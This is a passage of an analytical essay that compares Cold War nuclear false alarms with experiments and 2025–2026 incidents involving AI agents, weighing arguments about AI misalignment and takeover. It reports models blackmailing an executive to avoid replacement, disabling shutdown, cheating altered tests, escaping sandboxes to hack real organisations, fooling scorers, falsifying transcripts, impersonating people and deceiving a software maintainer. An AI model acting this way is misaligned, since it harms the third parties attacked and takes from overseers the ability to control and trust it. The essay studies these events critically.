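0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine has an incentive to leave the switch alone only while it is uncertain. The result assumes that the owner knows what is good for her and presses the button at the right time. So one of the leading advocates of the misalignment argument agrees with the critics that giving machines fixed goals is a bad way to design them, and has given a mathematical reason.

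The critics' question about whose goals count is harder to answer. Burden and colleagues define an aligned system as one that follows the values of a particular entity, which can be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Those values can differ widely. Running the factory around the clock, for example, might be worth −5 to the owner and 6 to workers who need the overtime. By this definition, a program that picks targets exactly as a general wishes is aligned with the general. The people it helps to kill have good reason to object, but the misalignment argument doesn't cover their objection.

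The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid choosing between people by proposing that machines should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, where their wishes agreed. He did not settle how much agreement would be enough. Edwards's history suggests a reason to worry about that omission, since Cold War governments often claimed to act for the whole free world.

The critics also say that talk of takeover hides the people who command machines. Sentences such as "AI will escape" do leave out whoever built the system and connected it to everything. But the misalignment argument, stated carefully, includes those people, because it begins with someone setting a goal and someone deciding to switch the machine on. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that machines could get the upper hand and that the danger was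 essentially "intellectual laziness", a human failing. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, takes extinction risk seriously and objects that some of the world's richest men may be deciding humanity's fate.

Takeover warnings are not always calls to join a national struggle. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, calls for the United States and China to stop it together.

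Gebru's complaint that talk of takeover draws attention away from present harms is about priorities, and could be right even if the risk of takeover is real. She and other critics point to racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and programs trained on artists' work without payment. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied in Tiku's report that algorithmic racism deserves a strong response and comes from the same root problem, AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. He added that the foundation had concentrated on speculative risks because others were neglecting them.

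Levine's common root covers only some of these harms. A lending program that turns down creditworthy Black applicants because of flawed data is misaligned, but when a company copies paintings without paying the artists, its program is doing what the company wants. Remedies for the first kind of harm may do little about the second, so a donor who funds only alignment research does neglect some of the harms.

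Concerns about jobs and about disobedient machines can still belong together. In a passage of *Cybernetics* that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces, Wiener worried that union officials were unprepared for questions about the existence of labor. He warned about disobedient machines within about a year of that passage.

### What Edwards has said since

Edwards later helped found a center that treats uncontrollable AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The physician Stephen Luby, who had not yet met him, wrote to propose a Stanford course on preventing human extinction, and Edwards accepted at once. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), the course covered nuclear war, climate change, plague and "uncontrollable artificial intelligence". In May 2020 the two men launched the Stanford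 Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which Open Philanthropy helped fund. SERI's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference* (2023) still listed Edwards as faculty co-director.

Edwards's own work at the initiative stayed closer to his other subject, climate change. His paper in the conference's proceedings, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* (2023), is about whether climate change is ungovernable. The program for the initiative's 2026 symposium (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2026) lists Stuart Russell as the opening speaker and does not list Edwards as a speaker, though that alone does not show that he has left.

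Tiku's report gives Edwards's views on AI in 2023. He had expected his students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, which he called "ultraserious", but some cared more about machines that might become as smart as people and destroy them. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered, "Not happening", and said there were too many humans in the loop and would be for another 20 or 30 years. He considered climate change the bigger threat, but ChatGPT and the rapid release of new models had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

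Edwards also criticized how the AI safety movement checks its ideas. He said its online forums worked somewhat like peer review, with authors revising their posts in response to comments, but cut out the academic world. This is a fair complaint about quality control, and it supports sending the arguments to outside experts. Edwards seemed to welcome that when he noted that Stanford would offer a regular class on alignment.

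Tiku attributes Edwards's skepticism partly to his book on the military origins of AI, but the reasons Edwards gives in the report do not include ideology. He rejects the specific claim that people will be unable to step in, and he gives a rough date until which he expects to be right. This is a better kind of answer to the misalignment argument than the ideology reading, because it can be tested against events. Recent incidents with AI agents are relevant evidence, and so is his own history of Igloo White, whose staff were in the loop throughout and still misread their screens.

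## False alarms and accidents in Cold War computer systems

The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are the best support for Edwards's confidence that people in the loop will be able to step in. Computers reported a nuclear attack, and people decided within minutes that none was coming. The alarms also test a possible objection to the closed-world thesis, that it focuses so much on the desire for control that it leaves out the loss of control.

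### The warning system

By the late 1970s, American satellites were used to detect the heat of missile engines, and radars to detect the missiles some minutes later. Planners wanted both because an event that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar at the same time. The data went to four command posts: NORAD, under a mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska; the Pentagon; and a reserve post in Maryland. The satellites and the radar for detecting submarine missiles sent data directly to all four. NORAD also sent the others its own analysis, so their officers could compare it with the direct data.

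Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the alarms, describe three levels of emergency conference in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers discussed odd signals in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one. Officers held 1,622 missile display conferences in 1979, more than four a day, and 2,228 in the first half of 1980, about twelve a day. Only 147 of these concerned possible threats to North America. The officers had a lot of practice in dismissing signals, which helped them handle false alarms but could have led them to dismiss a real attack.

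### November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, and the same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. A simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memo that White House aide William Odom forwarded as *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

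Later accounts made the story more dramatic. Flood, reviewing *The Closed World*, wrote that the world came "four minutes away from nuclear war". Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their planes. But Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Bomber crews did start their engines during another alarm the following June, so the later accounts may combine the two.

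The familiar claim that an operator loaded the wrong tape is doubtful. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, calls it a distortion. Data from the test software passed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce what had happened.

The collection also repeats a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide. Odom phones Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute from calling the president when Odom phones again to say that other sensors have detected nothing. Gates dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. June is more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The figure of 2,200 also fits the June fault, which filled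 messages with stray 2s.

Brown's memo may be too comforting, since he was reassuring a president after the story had reached the newspapers. According to a later release by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. His statement about the bombers is easier to trust, because hundreds of airmen would have known if it was false.

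The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet affairs, warned his colleagues that such alerts were not rare and said he found the complacency about them disturbing.

### June 1980

On June 3, 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more 18 seconds later. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected no missiles. SAC's duty controller still sent the crews of about 100 B-52 bombers to start their engines, so that the planes could escape if the attack was real. The screens cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

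Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers did not believe the alarm. The sensors had detected no launches, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

The fault was in a machine that prepared NORAD's messages for sending. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the same form as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The messages carried none of the usual error checks, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending. Even sending the sum of the digits with each message would probably have exposed the error, because a 200 would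 have arrived with a sum of 0.

NORAD left the equipment in the same configuration to see whether the error would return. It did on June 6, and SAC crews started their engines again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that officers resolved this alarm without a threat assessment conference. Engineers blamed the chip, but Brown told Carter that they could not make it fail again in tests.

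Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. But they found "an air of confusion" afterwards, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed false data.

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traced causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures back to 1970. That year the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made NORAD use the military's standard computers, which could not handle its workload. As a result, NORAD postponed 49 of the warning system's requirements. NORAD also tested software on the live system until after the 1979 alarm, when it built a separate test facility for $16 million. GAO called the failures preventable, but in 1985 it told Congress that false events were still occurring.

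### September 1983

In 1987 the computer scientist Alan Borning wrote that he could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had similar failures. One had occurred on September 26, 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on night duty in a bunker south of Moscow. New satellites that watched American missile fields reported one launch, then four more, and the computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether it was genuine.

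Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would use hundreds of missiles rather than five, and that he distrusted a system that the military had rushed into service. Soviet radars detected no missiles, but this could confirm his judgment only after enough minutes had passed for real ones to come over the horizon. Investigators eventually attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

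Petrov had no authority to launch Soviet missiles, though popular accounts sometimes say he refused to. His commanders and the country's leaders would have had to decide, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported differently. The timing was bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1. A 1990 report to the president, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

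Historians know about the alarm mainly from Petrov's interviews and the recollections of his commander, General Yury Votintsev, years later. This evidence is weaker than the American memos, which officials wrote within days. Petrov's main reason for dismissing the alarm was also a guess about what an attack would look like. It was a good guess, but it would have led him to dismiss a real attack if it had been small.

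### Accidents that systems make normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways its operators cannot foresee or observe. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to think.

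| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly line | Dam |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power plant |

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because complex, tightly coupled systems will have them sooner or later, even if they are rare and everyone is competent. Safety devices do not remove the problem, because each adds parts that can interact.

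Backup systems help less when their faults can share a cause. Suppose that two sensors each give a false warning in one hour out of 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will do so in the same hour about once in a million hours. If a shared cause, such as a fault in a common power supply, produces 1 percent of each sensor's false warnings, both sensors will give false warnings in the same hour about once in 100,000 hours, or ten times as often.

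*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) applied Perrow's idea to nuclear command. Borning agreed that the American alarms had come nowhere near starting a war, but he worried that American and Soviet forces had become coupled, so that each side's precautions could look to the other like preparations for an attack. During the Suez crisis in November 1956, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. In a calm week, someone would have checked each report separately and found that the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

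Borning thought that launch-on-warning, a policy of firing before enemy missiles land, would leave much less time for such checks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, testified that American forces were already "operationally geared" for it, whatever the official doctrine.

Borning thought the hardest problem was deciding in advance what a system should do. On October 5, 1960, NORAD's computers reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification, so a mathematical proof that the program met its specification would not have helped. Routine use quickly exposed the moon error, but no one could test the system under the conditions that mattered most, with the United States and the Soviet Union both on high alert.

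### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the view of Berkeley researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They argued that organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. American nuclear weapons were a hard case for Perrow because nobody had ever set one off by accident or started a war with one.

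Sagan's archival research uncovered a worse record. On October 28, 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey told NORAD that Cuba had launched a missile toward Tampa, Florida. No explosion followed. The operators had been running a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. Test data reached NORAD's live screens again in 1979, which suggests that NORAD had learned little from the first episode.

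A backup could also create a new danger. SAC kept a B-52 near the warning radar in Greenland so that its crew could report whether the station had been destroyed or had only lost contact. In January 1968 a B-52 on this duty crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had produced a nuclear explosion, the station might have gone silent just as it would have in an attack. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Sagan thinks that blaming a 46-cent chip or a careless operator let officials avoid admitting that they had designed the system badly.

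The Berkeley researchers could reply that people caught every one of these errors. The absence of an accidental war is weaker evidence than it seems, however. If the risk had been 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would still have been

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45 percent.

Sagan showed that the system was less safe than its managers believed, but no one can tell from the record how close any of the accidents came to war.

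### Three ways to escape control

Edwards's 1995 essay cites Borning's paper on the NORAD breakdowns, and Flood's review shows that *The Closed World* covers the 1979 alarm. Edwards treats the breakdowns much as he treats Igloo White's missing trucks, as evidence that officials had less control than they claimed. The closed-world thesis therefore includes loss of control, in the form of machines that fall short of what their owners promised.

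A system can escape its designers' control because it breaks, because the organization around it keeps it going, or because it pursues a goal they did not intend. The Cold War record documents breakdowns very well. The clearest example is the chip that failed in 1980. The 1979 alarm and the Soviet satellites' mistake also count as breakdowns, although a bad procedure caused the first and a gap in the design caused the second.

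Military procedures also began to turn machine warnings into action. In June 1980 the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff because the rules for a threat assessment conference required it. According to Hart and Goldwater, it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a bunker launch the country's missiles if they lost contact with its leaders and detected nuclear explosions. No false alarm set off a full chain of reactions. Borning's example of such a chain was the mobilization of 1914, which happened without computers.

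NORAD's warning computers could not have pursued a goal of their own. They processed sensor data, put it into messages and displayed it, but they had no objective to maximize and no set of plans to search. The moonrise alarm comes closest, because the program correctly followed a specification that did not account for the moon. But the false alarm served no goal of the program's, and the program did nothing to make people believe it, unlike the computer in *WarGames*.

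Research programs of the time could do something similar on a tiny scale. Around 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that generated rules of thumb and scored them by how much they contributed to useful discoveries. One rule got nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of rules credited with discovering others. Lenat had to stop the rule, but it controlled nothing outside the program.

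The absence of such behavior from the military record is therefore no evidence about machines that can choose their own steps, as current AI agents do. The safeguards that worked in 1980 were also suited to broken machines. Officers spotted the faulty chip because its errors made no sense and they had direct reports from the sensors. A machine that scored better when people believed its reports, like the factory program that gained by delaying the inventory figures, would have reason to produce plausible errors.

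## Experiments and incidents with AI agents

An AI agent has a task to finish, unlike NORAD's warning computers. It is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, that a developer has given a goal and tools, such as a way to run code or use websites. The model chooses one step after another until it stops. In 2025, researchers used invented settings to test whether agents would act against their designers' intentions. In 2026, agents did so on the open internet and broke into the computers of real organizations.

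### Blackmail in an invented office

The best-known laboratory test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which covered 16 models from several companies. In its main scenario, a model handles email for a fictional firm, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. Emails in the inbox show that an executive plans to replace the model at five that afternoon and is having an affair. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair 96 times, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 times.

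When the researchers tested each pressure alone, models still used blackmail, whether they faced only replacement or only a change in the firm's direction that conflicted with their instructions. With neither pressure, they almost never did. Explicit instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

Critics called the scenario contrived. An inbox that contains both a deadline and a secret resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on thrillers may continue the story. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a similar argument in the essay *the void* (2025), and added that models also learn from safety researchers' warnings about treacherous machines. Anthropic's researchers conceded that they had left the model few other options, and said they knew of no such behavior in ordinary use.

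Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised a different objection. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers had relied on anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behavior. Summerfield and colleagues asked for proper control conditions and plainer language in studies of AI scheming.

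The blackmail study answers them in part, because its variations are control conditions. Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. A model that was only playing along with an obvious fiction would be expected to do the reverse. But the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, not by random assignment, so something else could explain the gap, and what a model writes about its situation may not be what determines its behavior. The 96 percent figure also doesn't measure how often an email agent would blackmail someone in a real office, where it would have other options.

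In a less dramatic experiment, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions said to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model was told to finish the problems and also that it might not be able to. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. Palisade then ran much larger trials and found that several models still sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions, at rates that depended heavily on the wording. Self-preservation may therefore be the wrong explanation. A model that treats the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its problems would behave the same way, which is close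 to what Omohundro predicted.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the automatic checks in coding exercises to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails these checks, so a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one set of exercises. On another set, letting it stop and report the problem reduced its cheating from about half of runs to about a tenth.

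### A test with no answer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives the agent a software flaw to exploit in order to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Many of the agents found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data.

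OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts, and took no payment. By their count, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

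ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks began asking each other for help, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them then began trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

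The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping that its servers held clues. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer among their reasons. The scorer was the main reason for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed more interested in understanding how they were scored than in stealing the answers. OpenAI gives more weight to looking up solutions as a motive. The two explanations may differ little, since an agent could search another's records for either purpose.

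The attack also did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, which most of the agents already had.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One asked the others whether to email a dataset's owner, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would manipulate a real person. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, however, over 90 percent joined in. Three to six agents considered telling a human, but none did.

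These motives come from the agents' chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts. This text is useful evidence, but it may not give the real cause of an action. Wijk and colleagues had too much of it to read, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. They acknowledge that these agents made errors, and they cannot rule out deliberate deception, since the same model had taken part in the incident. OpenAI set the period under investigation, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential material. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

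The agents had also tampered with the evidence in about 7 percent of the transcripts, so that the record misrepresented what they had done. The cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer and almost never about fooling people. Still, the agents expected to score better if a report was believed, and they put a great deal of work into falsifying reports, a problem NORAD's officers did not face with the faulty chip.

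### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organization. Three organizations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

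The tests were exercises supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run its reasoning eventually recognized that the company was real, and it carried on.
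- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It first reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

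Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This view is reasonable for Mythos 5, which the prompt had misinformed, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model continued after recognizing the facts. The evidence of good behavior from the newest model comes from a single run, and Anthropic warns against reading much into it.

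### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident at AISI the same month. It covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unrequested actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to vouch for it, and, when challenged, edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

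Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used one model, the actions occurred in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent), one of 35 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs with other models. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

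AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Its evidence on this is mixed.

### What caused the incidents

The evidence that agents were pursuing a score is strongest at OpenAI. Before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was

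(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The 22 percent is lower than the developers' estimate of how many tasks are impossible, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted flags that agents had obtained in the wrong way. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, uses the phrase "genie behavior" in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). It suits a machine that carries out a request by means its owner would have forbidden. In 1960 Samuel had assured Wiener that a machine is not a genie.

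Some agents ended their own runs early to supply information to others, giving up their chance at the task, so pursuit of a score does not fully explain the behavior. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training in which agents are meant to work in teams. It also found that this communication, searching for hidden files and testing the limits of the tools all became more common during one training run behind the main model. Training rewarded the searching. Outside investigators have not yet established how much training contributed. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would work.

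Misconfigured tests explain more of what happened at Anthropic than at AISI or OpenAI. At Anthropic, a model that trusted its prompt had some reason to treat everything as an exercise. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly suggested that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. At OpenAI, the agents got around isolation that was in place.

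The case for blaming commercial haste rests on warnings that OpenAI missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes them from the company's technical report. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On July 4, heavy use by agents knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible did not know the board existed, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of trouble but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

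Overconfidence seems to describe what the organizations had in common better than commercial pressure does. A company under less pressure might have stopped to ask what the agents were doing in May, but AISI, which sells nothing, also ran its tests without live monitoring and admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Haste and overconfidence explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not why the agents set out to do these things.

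The evidence for stable unintended goals is weaker. An AI system classified 66 of the 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour as interested in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials for general use, but the investigators did not check the classification closely. The misalignment argument predicts this interest in machines with almost any goal. However, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, and a goal that depends so much on the setting is not very stable. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

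The agents seem to have learned in training to get past obstacles, and to have kept doing so in tests that rewarded or provoked the habit. The evidence does not show that they had a goal of their own. The misalignment argument does not depend on such a goal, since the factory program that delays inventory reports is also only carrying out its assigned task.

### Incidents since October

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on a report by BleepingComputer, says that about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on October 20. Over three hours, Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a decoy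 and more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation records. Some agents posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognized the copy and returned to the real site.

Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. If the claim is right, a third company's models behave the same way under the same pressure. The order never to give up makes the result less surprising, though it did not include an instruction to impersonate anyone.

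On November 18, OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident that fits the score explanation poorly. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent, after its working context was reset, wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training its models to resist hidden malicious instructions, but says it is uncertain.

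Nobody knows how common such events are. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, but the figure is hard to interpret until someone separates the trivial incidents from the serious ones. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, citing at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces these risks. It has agreed to let METR and three other groups study its internal models, but it can withhold some material. One of the four, Apollo Research, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.

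### What each side can claim

The incidents provide considerable support for Edwards's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic each built a world they wrongly believed was sealed. OpenAI's engineers cleared the message board in early July, but agents had rebuilt it by July 8, which recalls Edwards's description of a "leaky container" that its keepers were constantly patching. AISI is an exception because it deliberately opened its test to the internet.

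The incidents count more strongly against Edwards's reason for doubting a takeover, which is that too many humans are in the loop. In 1980 officers watching the warning screens around the clock recognized a false alarm within minutes, but in 2026 the people responsible for the agents took much longer.

| | Internet access | Extent | Delay before the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the block | About 1,200 agents | 11 days from the rebuilt message board |
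| Anthropic | Open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs | Up to about three months |
| AISI | Open on purpose | 10 of 122 runs | Up to three days |

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, and AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert. Edwards could fairly say that people stepped in both times, but they were in the loop only in the sense that they could step in once they looked. In the Anthropic case, nobody was looking. The research model stopped by itself, and the package registry's security software removed the malicious package.

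Supporters of the ideology reading can point to how people talked about the incidents. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The title describes a failure in American laboratories as an assault on the country. In November, after computer failures at Microsoft, an American airline and the aviation authority, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a contact of his thought superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin was 98 percent certain that there had been no attack. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* says that investigators found ordinary causes, such as a router installation. Cold War imagery may help explain why such failures so readily raised fears of AI.

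If Nostalgebraist is right that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from stories and warnings about rebellious machines, the imagery that the ideology reading identifies could help cause the conduct people fear. That would be a reason to choose training text carefully, but not to discount the danger, since an attack on a company's servers does the same damage whether or not the attacker learned from fiction.

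The militarized-fantasy reading does little to explain why the agents exceeded their tasks. Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI wanted them to attack Hugging Face or deceive a software maintainer. The reports attribute these acts to tasks, scores, training and mistakes, and these explanations don't require an enemy or a theory of global control. Critics who want attention on the people behind the machines can find them in the same reports, which describe who left a connection open and who failed to pass on a warning.

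People who fear a takeover can claim that agents have now done, on a small scale, several things that the misalignment argument predicted. The agents sought access they did not need, worked around controls, falsified records and continued after writing that they should not. Stuart Russell said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computers. OpenAI gave a somewhat narrower account, in which agents gained full administrator access to one research cluster and the company began shutting down the runs once it noticed. People could take back everything the agents held.

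Amodei's forecast goes much further. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines. He heads a competing company and was extrapolating from one incident. By September 2027, people will be able to compare his forecast with what agents can do.
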